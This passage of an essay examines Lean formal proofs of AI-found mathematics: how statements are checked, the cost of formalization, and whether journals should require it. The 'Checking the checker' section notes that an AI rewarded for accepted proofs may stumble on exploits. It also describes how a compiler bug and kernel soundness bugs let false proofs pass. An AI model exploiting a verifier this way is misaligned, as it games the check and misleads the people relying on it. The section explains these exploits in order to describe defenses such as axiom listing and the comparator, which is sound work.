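Someone who only wants to know whether the Freiman–Ruzsa theorem is true can ignore most of the 910 declarations, but has to check the theorem's statement and the standard definitions it uses. The theorem concerns a set A of n-bit strings, which are added bit by bit without carrying. If A + A has at most K times as many elements as A, then A fits inside at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a subgroup no larger than A.

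The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it takes one line, uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, and was already in Mathlib. According to The Next Web, a program confirmed that the 13-million-line proof established this exact statement. Buzzard also asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, in case something had tampered with Lean, and it returned about 100 lines.

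Readers have much more to check in a formalized textbook, because the project's purpose is to provide definitions and intermediate theorems that other people will build on. ATLAS has more than 45,000 declarations, and an error in a basic one, such as the definition of a manifold, can spoil everything that depends on it.

The formal statements in new research papers can also be difficult to check. In December 2025, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) started a discussion about what should count as a Lean proof of a new result. Chow replied that a famous conjecture is a much easier case than an ordinary lemma in a preprint, because many people have already examined the conjecture's formal version. For the lemma, an average referee would have to decide alone whether the formal and informal statements agree, even if the author is honest and helpful. Boris Alexeev thought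 that formal statements that don't match the informal ones were the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

### Checking the checker

Readers also need to know that the computer checked the statement in front of them. Lean's reference manual separates honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit the software. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs may discover such an exploit by trial and error, without intending any harm.

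The simplest precaution is to list the axioms a proof relies on, using Lean's command `#print axioms`. An ordinary Lean proof relies on at most three standard axioms, so any others need an explanation. In 2025, a Lean user noticed that some proofs in the paper on the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were invalid. Because of a bug in an old version of Lean, a failed search had inserted `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, without a warning. Running `#print axioms` would have revealed the placeholder.

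The same command exposes the bug that security researchers used in September 2026 to produce a short, false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains the bug, which is in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. By definition, the function returns an empty result if someone asks for one byte at an enormously high position, past the end of the text. The faster compiled version returned the whole text instead.

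Lean lets users prove facts by running compiled code. They could therefore prove from a definition that its result was empty, and from its compiled code that the result was "a truly marvelous proof". These contradict each other, and any theorem follows from a contradiction. Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks. The kernel had no bug, but the proof required it to trust the compiler, and this trust appeared as a fourth axiom. The developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

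Listing the axioms a proof uses may not reveal that a program has added an unchecked theorem to Lean's memory. The tool lean4checker catches this by rechecking the stored proofs with the kernel. It doesn't show whether someone changed the meaning of the statement, as in the example where every power equals 1.

For that, Lean's developers provide a comparator, which Reservoir's *Comparator* describes. The reader, or someone the reader trusts, writes a short challenge file that contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The comparator then does the following:

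1. It builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, so that harmful code can't alter the challenge file.
2. It checks that the submitted theorem matches the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It sends the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user chooses, through the nanoda kernel as well.

The comparator would reject the false proof from September because of the extra axiom, and the toy version of Fermat's Last Theorem because of the changed definition. It would accept the theorem about a prime equal to 4 if the challenge file contained the same impossible hypotheses.

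It also can't check whether a definition is acceptable when the challenge leaves that definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks for a statement P, meant to be either "true" or "false", and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when P does. Someone can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Reservoir warns that such answers always need another check, possibly by a person.

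**Independent kernels.** In July 2026, even the comparator could accept a false theorem if it used only Lean's own kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar exploited the kernel bug with a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the conjecture that a simple rule for halving even numbers and enlarging odd ones always leads to 1. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

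They then looked for similar problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists fixes for five definite soundness bugs, which could let someone prove a false statement. Two of the five could get past a comparator that used only Lean's kernel. AI helps people find such bugs as well as exploit them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding one of the other three.

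A second kernel helps only if it doesn't have the same bugs. Lean4lean is a direct adaptation of the official kernel and probably shares some of its errors, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. Running more kernels takes little time. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the fastest kernel rechecked all of Mathlib in 63 seconds.

Anthropic reports that the Fermat proof uses only the three standard axioms and passed checks with both the comparator and nanoda. The theorem's statement is also familiar, so readers have very little left to verify themselves.

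The table shows a check that catches each kind of failure:

| Failure | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| A lemma still contains `sorry` | List of axioms |
| The proof relies on an extra axiom or on compiled code | List of axioms |
| A program adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel | lean4checker |
| The submission changes a definition used in the statement | Comparator |
| One kernel has a bug | A second, independent kernel |
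| One proof exploits bugs in two kernels | Updated versions or a third kernel, with no guarantee |
| The statement has an impossible hypothesis, a wrong definition or a missing part | A reader who knows the mathematics |
| The formal proof avoids an error in the informal one | Comparing the two proofs step by step |

Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that Tao announced in August 2026, is meant to reduce how much of this checking readers must do. *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, says a reader has to confirm that the proof passes, that it uses no cheats such as added axioms, and that the formal statement matches the informal one. Reservoir's *PalomarTemplate* recommends that contributors put the formal statement in a short file separate from the proof. Software can do most of the first two checks, and the short file makes the third easier.

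### How long does human review take?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of review time per theorem. Neither Meek and colleagues nor Rammal and colleagues report how long their experts worked. One of the few figures available is from Buzzard, who checked the Grothendieck counterexample in less than five minutes, but that was an easy case for an expert.

If each statement took 5 minutes, one person would need about 240 hours, or six working weeks, to review the 2,855 targets that passed in ATLAS. At 30 minutes each, the review would take about 36 weeks. Neither figure includes time for the other declarations, some of which are definitions that the targets depend on.

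If a professional's time costs $100,000 a year, a 5-minute review costs about $4.50 and a 30-minute review about $27. Jana and colleagues' better system spent roughly $8 on AI for each theorem it formalized correctly. So for single theorems, human review may already cost more than writing the formal proof.

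## How much does a formal proof add to an AI system's cost of finding a result?

When an AI system has to discover a theorem before anyone can formalize it, the useful figure is how much the formal proof adds to the cost of the discovery:

overhead = (cost with a formal proof − cost without one) ÷ cost without one

If a search takes 100 hours and the formal proof brings the total to 120, the overhead in time is 20%. The same formula works for money. For the share of problems solved, a loss is a negative number, so a system that solves 50 problems in prose but only 40 in Lean has an overhead of −20%. The three overheads can be very different. For example, running more agents at once may save time without saving money.

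Some AI systems search for a proof directly in a formal language, while others find one in prose and then translate it into a formal language. Human experts have to check the prose proofs, according to Aarhus University, where one of the researchers behind Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works.

### Searching directly in Lean

AlphaProof Nexus is a system of the first kind. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on 353 open problems from Erdős and his collaborators that already had formal statements. It solved nine (2.5%), at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each.

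The user supplies a Lean file with the theorem stated but not proved, and agents revise it in the same kind of loop that the textbook systems use. Other models rank the unfinished attempts so that later agents can build on the most promising ones. The search stops when a proof is complete or after 3,000 rounds.

One logged attempt at Problem 125 illustrates such a search. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, is whether the sums of a number in A and a number in B make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, for all large N. An agent decided that the answer was no and wrote a Lean outline with four lemmas. AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that the agent can call on, proved three of them. The agent judged the fourth too big to prove in one go and split it into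 smaller lemmas, including one that some power of 3 is close in ratio to some power of 4. AlphaProof then proved all of these.

The few hundred dollars per problem leave out the 344 failures. If every one of the 353 attempts had cost $300, each solved problem would have cost

353 × $300 ÷ 9 ≈ $12,000

The true figure may be higher, because the failed searches ran to the limit. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which problems were tractable took a lot of computing. They also tested a much simpler agent, which only alternates between writing Lean and compiling it, and it also solved all nine problems. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the simpler agent on the two hardest problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others.

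Some of the cost arises only because the search is formal. In *h1* (2026), a later system tried six of the same problems, and every attempt at problem 125 hit Lean's time limits. AlphaProof Nexus also had to solve some problems twice. For two of them, the formal statements used the wrong notion of density, and the system proved these statements before people corrected them and ran it again.

These results don't show how much overhead formal proof adds, because nobody has run the same agents on the same 353 problems in prose. The successes are concentrated in fields that Mathlib covers well, such as combinatorics and number theory. Having to work in Lean is probably a greater disadvantage in fields that Mathlib covers less well.

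### Translating only what succeeds

A system that searches for proofs in prose can translate only the successful ones into Lean. Suppose the search costs $300 per problem and solves one problem in 40, so each solved problem costs $12,000. Translating the successful proof for another $300 adds 2.5%. A system that searches directly in Lean also incurs the cost of formalization on failed attempts. If working in Lean makes every attempt 20% more expensive and the success rate stays the same, each solved problem also costs 20% more.

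But a prose system often can't tell which of its proofs are right. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier DeepMind sweep of Erdős problems in which experts graded 200 candidate solutions and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct", which is 13 solutions, or about one in 15. Trying to translate 15 candidates for each correct one, at $300 each, would cost $4,500 per solved problem and raise the overhead from 2.5% to 37.5%. Experts could read the candidates first instead, but that would replace computing costs with human time.

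Results that an AI system finds in prose can be translated into formal proofs afterward. The system in *LeanMarathon* formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems. The main result of one paper came from Aletheia, a DeepMind agent that works in prose, and its formal version took about 8,500 lines.

### Navier–Stokes: 88 hours plus 17

The clearest measurement for the second design comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A group of about 10,000 agents, running on an internal model, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The overhead in elapsed time was

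(105 − 88) ÷ 88 ≈ 19%

The added cost in money is much less certain, because OpenAI has not published what the formalization cost. It reports using about 130 billion output tokens to resolve the problem. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would cost $15 million at Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion tokens would cost about $6.5 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives a consistent estimate of several million dollars from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI.

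The table applies costs from other projects to the 166-page informal paper and treats the $6.5 million as the cost of the search alone.

| Basis for the estimate | Cost of formalization | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per page, as for the combinatorics textbook | $33,000 | 0.5% |
| $1,409 per page, as for Lie groups in ATLAS | $234,000 | 3.6% |
| 6 billion output tokens, as for Fermat's Last Theorem | $300,000 | 4.6% |
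| A blog reader's guess | $1–2 million | 15–31% |

The first row is probably too low, since Mathlib has large gaps in partial differential equations, the problem's field. The guess in the last row comes from a comment on a blog post by John D. Cook and has no stated source. The range is wide, but in every row formalization costs much less than the search.

The percentage a formal proof adds varies by result. The cost of translation depends on the proof's length and what the library lacks, not on how hard the proof was to find, so the percentage is higher for results that cost less to find. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, August 2026) repeats OpenAI's figure of less than $2,000 in tokens for each of ten new results. If one of these results cost the full $2,000 and its proof ran to 20 pages, formalizing it at $27 per page, the illustrative rate for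 the optimization papers, would add $540, or 27%. Willison points out that the $2,000 excludes the problems OpenAI tried without success, and counting those would lower the percentage.

### Did the cost fall ten-thousandfold?

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, wrote that AI had lowered the cost of formalization by four orders of magnitude. He started from Barendregt and Wiedijk's 40 hours per textbook page and supposed that a research page takes 20 times as much effort:

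166 pages × 40 hours × 20 = 132,800 person-hours

Dividing by 17 hours gives about 7,800, which he rounded up to 10,000.

The factor of 20 is an assumption, and earlier projects suggest a lower one. Formalizing Larson's theorem took about two and a half weeks per page, and Flyspeck took about three, even counting the work on its large computations. At three weeks per page, formalizing the Navier–Stokes paper would take about 20,000 person-hours, and the ratio would drop to about 1,200.

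The 132,800 hours also can't be compared directly with the 17 hours, because the first figure is the total time worked by everyone involved and the second is elapsed time. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents worked on the formalization. If there were 100, it took 1,700 agent-hours, but if there were 10,000, as in the search, it took 170,000, more than Cook's figure for people.

Money is a better basis for a claim about cost. At $100,000 a year, Cook's 132,800 hours would cost about $7.2 million, so the formalization would have to cost $720 for a ten-thousandfold saving. It was about 220 times cheaper than human work at the lowest estimate in the table above, $33,000, and four to seven times cheaper at the reader's $1–2 million. If people needed only 20,000 hours, their work would cost about $1.1 million, and at the reader's figure the AI system might have saved no money.

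GPT-6 Astra clearly saved calendar time. It finished overnight, while fifteen people working full-time would need about eight months to do 20,000 hours of work.

### The same problems in prose and in Lean

The fairest way to measure how many results a model loses when it must prove them formally is to give it the same problems in prose and in Lean. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) does this for three models with 200 problems in mathematical analysis, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from PhD qualifying exams. Each model had one attempt per problem in prose, graded by GPT-5.5, and 32 attempts per problem in Lean.

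| Model | Solved in prose | Solved in Lean | Overhead in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 165 | 1 | −99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 151 | 9 | −94% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 108 | 1 | −99% |

An AI grader may pass some faulty proofs, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. A more important limitation is that the models wrote each Lean proof in one go, without seeing any error messages. People don't write Lean that way, and neither do AlphaProof Nexus or the systems that formalized textbooks.

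*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on a benchmark of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, divided into a basic and an advanced set. With 128 separate attempts at each problem, the model solved 20% of the basic set in Lean and 3% of the advanced set. Giving it a correct prose proof to translate raised neither figure, so its difficulty was with writing Lean, not with the mathematics. When it made a single attempt and could revise it up to 20 times using the error messages, it solved 37% of the basic set. The paper's system, also called LEAP, uses the same model but splits hard problems into lemmas and stores the ones it has proved for reuse. It solved 83% of the basic set and 57% of the advanced set.

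Human graders gave the older Gemini 2.5 Pro 55% and 18% for its prose proofs of the same problems. LEAP had a newer model and far more computing power, so this comparison doesn't show that Lean is an advantage. But LEAP's results suggest that the near-total loss in *MA-ProofBench* comes largely from how the models were used. The remaining loss depends on the subject. LEAP solved every problem in algebra and number theory but only 2 of the 14 in geometry, where olympiad problems are hard to express in Lean.

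Requiring formal proofs on the 2025 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, took AI systems extra time but did not reduce the number of problems they eventually solved. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's system had proved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean when the competition ended and proved the other four over the following days, so a system writing proofs in prose could not have solved more. LEAP later solved all 12 as well. Its running times totaled 822 minutes, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver, though the two systems ran on different models.

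Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) don't settle whether AI systems find proofs more easily in prose than in a formal language, though they are often taken as evidence for prose. In 2024, Google DeepMind's formal systems solved four of the six problems after people translated them by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, according to DeepMind's account, quoted by Willison, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, a DeepMind model working in prose won gold within the time limit. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, gives its score as 35 out of 42, the same as OpenAI's. But models improved a lot in that year, and Kung and colleagues note that Aristotle, which writes its proofs in Lean, also reached a gold-medal score in 2025. RedNote's perfect score in 2026 would have to be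 compared with a Lean result from a similar system.

Gaps like these can also close within months. In April 2026, *Discover and Prove* reported that leading language models were over 80% accurate in prose on PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, while formal systems were less than 10% accurate. By June, Kung and colleagues described the same benchmark as saturated, meaning that it had become so easy for good formal systems that it no longer distinguished between them.

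Formal proofs of competition problems are now cheap in absolute terms. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, tested 14 models on an easier and a harder sample of 50 problems each. The two best models each solved about 90% of one of the samples, at an average of up to 7.5 cents per attempt, and two much cheaper models averaged less than a cent per correct proof. *Eureka* (2026) reports 17 cents per PutnamBench problem, including failed attempts. Harder proofs cost more. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), one algebra problem cost $17.26, or $4.56 when the system had access to its earlier attempts. These are total costs, so subtracting the price of a prose proof would give a lower figure for the cost that formal proof adds.

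### Does writing Lean hinder the search or help it?

Models plausibly reason better in prose than in a formal language. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that prose can express the same idea in many ways, while one misplaced bracket can invalidate a formal proof. On this view, models learn the general shape of an argument, which is enough for prose but not for a proof assistant. Training also favors prose because, as Asperti and colleagues describe, models learn much of their mathematics from it.

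The argument is strongest against systems that reason only in Lean, and few current ones do. LEAP writes an informal proof before each formal one, and the agents in AlphaProof Nexus plan in ordinary language between edits. Error messages also help a model fix mistakes such as a misplaced bracket.

Checking each step early can speed up a search. Anthropic says that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results. Claude often formalizes a result while it is still working on the proof, and it appears to test its ideas with the finished parts, much as it does with numerical simulations. AlphaProof can also help its users test ideas, because it sometimes proves that a proposed lemma is false. If this saves more work than writing the formal text takes, the system finds results faster with Lean than without it.

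Anthropic's observation is an impression unsupported by measurements. Tsoukalas and colleagues also credit compiler feedback for part of their simple agent's success, but they didn't test a version without it. A direct test would run one model on the same open problems with the same budget, giving it Lean in only half the runs. Experts would have to grade the prose proofs, which may be why nobody seems to have run such a test on open problems.

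### The cost of waiting

Even a small overhead can matter when two groups are racing. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and on an easier version of the Navier–Stokes prize problem. Scientific American dates their Euler proof to August 15, 2026, and Quanta Magazine reports that they had verified it in Lean by August 22. The week between those dates is about 2% of the year they had spent on the problem.

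The pair went public on September 7, after word of their progress had reached OpenAI, and OpenAI announced its own result 12 hours later. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, Buckmaster held back the Navier–Stokes result because its Lean verification had not finished. If another group had published during the wait, the pair could have lost priority.

For the Euler result, though, writing a readable version took longer than the work in Lean. They were still working on it more than two weeks after the verification, and Buckmaster apologized for releasing one of their papers as "AI slop". *Navier-Stokes and Lean* describes the formal proof as a new kind of time-stamp, which lets mathematicians claim a theorem before they have written it up readably. OpenAI's formalization, too, was complete on September 6, two days before the announcement.

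The wait for formal proofs grows when a group has hundreds of results to release. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised to add more formalizations as the company obtained them. Roughly 400 of its 722 papers had no Lean code yet, so OpenAI would have had to hold them back if it had waited for a formal proof of every result. The average result had taken only the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking to find.

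## When is it worth requiring formal proofs?

A formal-output requirement is a rule that a claimed result must come with a formal proof. A journal could impose one on its authors, or an AI developer on its own models. It affects only those who would otherwise leave out the formal proof, so the extra work it creates depends on how many authors would write one anyway.

### When authors would switch by choice

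Wiedijk suggested in 2000 that there is a "de Bruijn threshold", a de Bruijn factor below which people start using a proof assistant for serious work, such as verifying their own mathematics or communicating its exact details. He thought the threshold probably varied with the kind of mathematics. He hoped it was not below 1, because he doubted that the factor could ever fall that far.

Later measurements suggest that length isn't what keeps mathematicians from writing formal proofs. The de Bruijn factor was below 1 for a page of number theory and for the union-closed proof, but few mathematicians have switched to formal proofs. In *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, Riehl estimates that most mathematics departments have few people, if any, who actively work with proof assistants.

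Kontorovich expects mathematicians to adopt formalization once it saves them time, as they did with LaTeX, the typesetting system built on TeX. When Donald Knuth released TeX in 1978, mathematicians wrote their papers by hand, gave them to secretaries and waited weeks or months for a typed version. Kontorovich defines the "Knuth factor" as the time needed to develop and write up a result in LaTeX, divided by the time needed by hand. By his account it fell below 1 around 1990, and nearly everyone soon switched, although nobody forced them to. LaTeX also helped with the research, because authors could keep a working document and rearrange its lemmas as they went.

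He forecasts the same for formal proofs once the formalization factor falls below 1. In September 2025 he thought Mathlib could be large enough for many core areas within five to ten years.

The Knuth factor leaves out the time it takes to learn the system, so some authors may not switch even after formal work becomes faster. Others switch early because they value certainty. Bernstein wrote formal proofs even though his formalization factor was about 1.2. Cook has used AI to write formal proofs that check the mathematics in a blog post, a job he would never have paid a person to do.

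### Whom a requirement binds

A requirement to write formal proofs applies even to people who still take much longer to work formally. Suppose four authors each need 10 weeks to discover a result and write it up, and their formalization factors are 0.9, 1.2, 2 and 10. If they can choose, only the author with a factor of 0.9 saves time by working formally. A requirement would add 2, 10 and 90 weeks to the other three authors' work. The author with a factor of 10, who probably works in a field that Mathlib barely covers, accounts for almost nine-tenths of the added time.

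A formal proof also helps referees, who have less to check, and readers, who are less likely to build on a false theorem. Because the author does the work while other people get much of the benefit, requiring formal proofs can be worthwhile even when few authors would choose to write them.

### A break-even rule

If everyone's costs count, a formal proof is worth requiring when

cost of the formal proof + cost of reviewing its statements < refereeing saved + (chance of error × harm)

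The chance of error is the chance that a false theorem would get past the referees if there were no formal proof. The harm is mainly the work that other people would then waste because of the false theorem.

Take a 30-page journal paper, and suppose professional time costs $54 an hour, or about $100,000 a year. The following numbers are illustrative:

- Reviewing the formal statements takes 4 hours, or $216.
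- Referees save 20 hours, or $1,080, because they no longer check the proof.
- The chance of error is 2%.
- The harm is $20,000 for an ordinary result and $1 million for one that many others build on. The expected harm is therefore $400 or $20,000.

The prices per page, taken from the earlier estimates, are $2,170 for human work, $200 for a combinatorics textbook, $1,409 for notes on Lie groups and $27 for optimization papers.

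| Result and price per page | Formal proof and review | Refereeing saved and harm avoided | Worth requiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, by hand at $2,170 | $65,316 | $1,480 | No |
| Ordinary, AI at $200 | $6,216 | $1,480 | No |
| Ordinary, AI at $27 | $1,026 | $1,480 | Yes |
| Widely used, by hand at $2,170 | $65,316 | $21,080 | No |
| Widely used, AI at $200 | $6,216 | $21,080 | Yes |
| Widely used, AI at $1,409 | $42,486 | $21,080 | No |

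For an ordinary paper, requiring a formal proof is worth it if formalization costs less than about $42 per page. Even at $27, the benefit exceeds the cost by only a small margin. If the author spends two days directing the AI system, that adds $864 and the cost exceeds the benefit.

When AI generates many proofs, most of the benefit of requiring formal ones is the expert time saved. In the DeepMind sweep of Erdős problems, 13 of 200 candidate solutions were meaningfully correct. Suppose each candidate is 10 pages long, trying to formalize it costs $27 per page whether or not the attempt succeeds, and an expert needs 5 hours on average to judge it. Reading all 200 costs $54,000, and so does trying to formalize them. But reading them takes 1,000 hours of expert time, while reviewing the statements of the 13 that pass takes 6.5 hours, at half an hour each. The AI developer also pays for the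 formalization, whereas volunteers usually do the reading.

If experts could reject most bad proofs within an hour, reading would cost less but still take hundreds of hours.

Kontorovich argues that making AI more reliable isn't enough. He imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He wouldn't rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the wrong one. He would happily use a system that produced only 10 papers a year, each with a formal proof. Human papers also contain errors, but he says readers can judge them by signs such as the quality of the exposition, while papers from a single AI system all look equally trustworthy.

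His argument is strongest when results build on one another. If a theorem depends on 50 papers and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Someone who needs only one of the papers faces a 1% risk of error, which many readers would accept.

### What referees and readers gain

De Bruijn wrote in 1991 that referees of a computer-checked paper could "concentrate on whether the paper is interesting and new". Bernstein, who quotes this passage, adds that proof checking often delays acceptance, so authors who need publications have a reason to make the referee's work easier.

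The $1,080 saving in the example depends on referees not checking the informal proof. If they check it anyway, the requirement no longer pays for an ordinary paper at any of the prices in the table. Riehl was still waiting for a referee's report on an 87-page paper when she gave her talk, even though she had submitted it with a library of proofs checked in the proof assistant Agda.

Riehl, who edits a journal in a field whose papers are long and technical, worries more about AI-written proofs that look right. One of her students asked Google's Gemini whether the orthogonal matrices form a subspace, which would require their sums and multiples to be orthogonal too. Gemini defined both terms correctly but wrongly answered yes. The identity matrix is orthogonal, but twice the identity is not.

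Current models rarely make such elementary mistakes, but subtler ones still get through. Xena reports that a sign error has led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's 722 papers, none of which came with Lean code.

Riehl proposes that mathematicians should not count an AI-generated text as a proof unless it comes with a formalization of all its definitions, theorems and proofs. A proof assistant must accept the formalization, and human referees must vet both the text and the formalization.

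Individual readers can already impose a similar rule. According to an account quoted by skybrian-links, when someone sent Buzzard the counterexample to Grothendieck's question, which was 12 pages of specialized algebra, he replied that he was not reading AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a Lean version, so he did not have to read the informal one.

### Does certification crowd out understanding?

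Many critics object that mathematicians want understanding, which a certificate of correctness doesn't provide. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) opens with William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". After Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from.

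In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading its proof, criticizing it and using it. This process depends on scarce human attention, so they regard OpenAI's mass release as a kind of pollution.

These are good reasons not to accept a formal proof by itself, but they are weaker objections to Riehl's proposal to require one alongside a readable text. The requirement would save some attention, because nobody would have to study a proof that failed the check, but it would not help readers choose among the proofs that passed.

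Formal proofs that are easy to produce could also discourage people from explaining results. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote down the proof. He thinks claiming the result removed everyone else's incentive to write it up. A formal proof without a readable version could have the same effect.

In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) describes typical AI-written formal proofs as disorganized and "write-only". A rule that requires only that the code compile would encourage more of them. Tan formalized the disproof, a result in number theory, without AI assistance. For a case that the original paper left open, however, Tan took a formal proof written mostly by GPT-6 Astra, reworked it by hand, and added it to the library.

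Another complaint is that readers who trust Lean are still relying on authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes Lean-verified claims but does not know they are true until he has studied them himself. The same applies to a theorem that a reader accepts because a journal published it, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the Lean check.

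### Who would find a requirement hardest to meet?

Requiring formal proofs would create the most work for authors in fields without good libraries. In the example, the requirement isn't worthwhile if formalization takes as much work as in the Lie groups case, even for a widely used result.

Missing definitions also make the statements harder to review. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 56 hours to read them, compared with the 4 hours assumed for the journal paper. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

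A requirement could therefore steer people toward subjects that are easy to formalize. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement by mathematicians and other scholars, warns that research questions may gain priority because they suit automated tools, regardless of their deeper significance. It also points out that researchers lose out if they lack access to AI or don't want to use tools from companies whose values they reject. The $810 for the cheap formalization in the example is a small sum for a well-funded group but an obstacle for someone without a grant. A journal could remove that obstacle by running the AI system itself.

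### Should AI-written proofs meet a higher standard?

Buzzard (2025), in *Discussion*, told the Lean community about Riehl's proposal, and a long debate followed. Chow worried that the proposal set a double standard and that nobody could clearly separate human proofs from AI proofs. Mathematicians have used computers in proofs for decades. Chow had served on a committee that awarded a prize for a proof that depended on a Mathematica notebook, although running the notebook required a paid license and a component he had to request by email.

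Chow also predicted that many authors would lie about using AI if admitting it meant months of work with a proof assistant. Jason Rute had already met a PhD student who hid that a key idea in their thesis came from a language model.

Riehl replied that the higher standard was deliberate. Human authors usually know more than they write down, so they can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof has a mistake. In terms of the break-even rule, a theorem is less likely to be false than its proof is to contain an error, and the gap may be larger for human authors. Guo (2026) argues in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that mathematicians should instead judge correctness by the same standard whether or not an author used AI.

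Chow's point about authors lying about their use of AI was strong in 2025 but has weakened as costs have fallen. Authors have much less reason to lie if a formal proof takes days and costs a few hundred dollars. They still have a strong incentive to do so in fields without formal libraries.

### What existing rules ask for

The main guidelines from 2026 recommend formal proofs but do not strictly require them. The Leiden Declaration, dated June 2 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, asks authors to help reviewers by "providing formal proofs where feasible and appropriate". It suggests that mathematical organizations might insist on formal verification "when appropriate" for results obtained by automated methods, as one of several options that include human descriptions of the central arguments.

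The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) made a more specific proposal on September 29 in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). AGMAI formed to advise OpenAI, according to the blog post *A Modest Proposal*. The group received over 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians before writing its recommendations.

AGMAI applies different rules depending on whether a person understands the paper, which avoids some of Chow's difficulties. If a mathematician fully understands the paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual process of preprint, peer review and talks is enough, even if AI found the proof. If nobody understands it yet, the AI developer should formalize the proof "as far as possible" and include a challenge file for Lean's comparator. If formalizing the whole paper would take too long, the developer should state clearly how much of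 it has a formal proof.

The challenge file addresses Rute's complaint on Lean Zulip that there was no clear guidance on how to verify a contentious theorem. Without such details, a paper can satisfy a rule requiring formal proofs without formalizing its main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a rule requiring only "some Lean code" would have accepted those too.

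The Erdős problems website offers guidance on increasing confidence in AI-generated proofs. In a February 2026 post about it, Tao recommended Lean formalizations but warned that those written by AI without expert supervision can be worthless, for example if they add axioms or misstate the problem.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, an AI benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, requires formal proofs. It contains 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and an AI system gets credit for a problem only if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Requiring formal proofs is practical here because every system works on the same problems, so people have to review each formal statement only once.

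Formal proofs are central to specialist journals such as Formalized Mathematics, which is devoted to work in Mizar. No general mathematics journal appears to have required formal proofs for publication by December 2026, although a rule at a single journal would be easy to miss.

### Requiring only part of a formalization

A partial requirement can provide much of the benefit for a fraction of the work. In the easiest version, authors write only their main theorems and definitions in Lean and leave the proofs informal, which forces them to state exactly what they are claiming.

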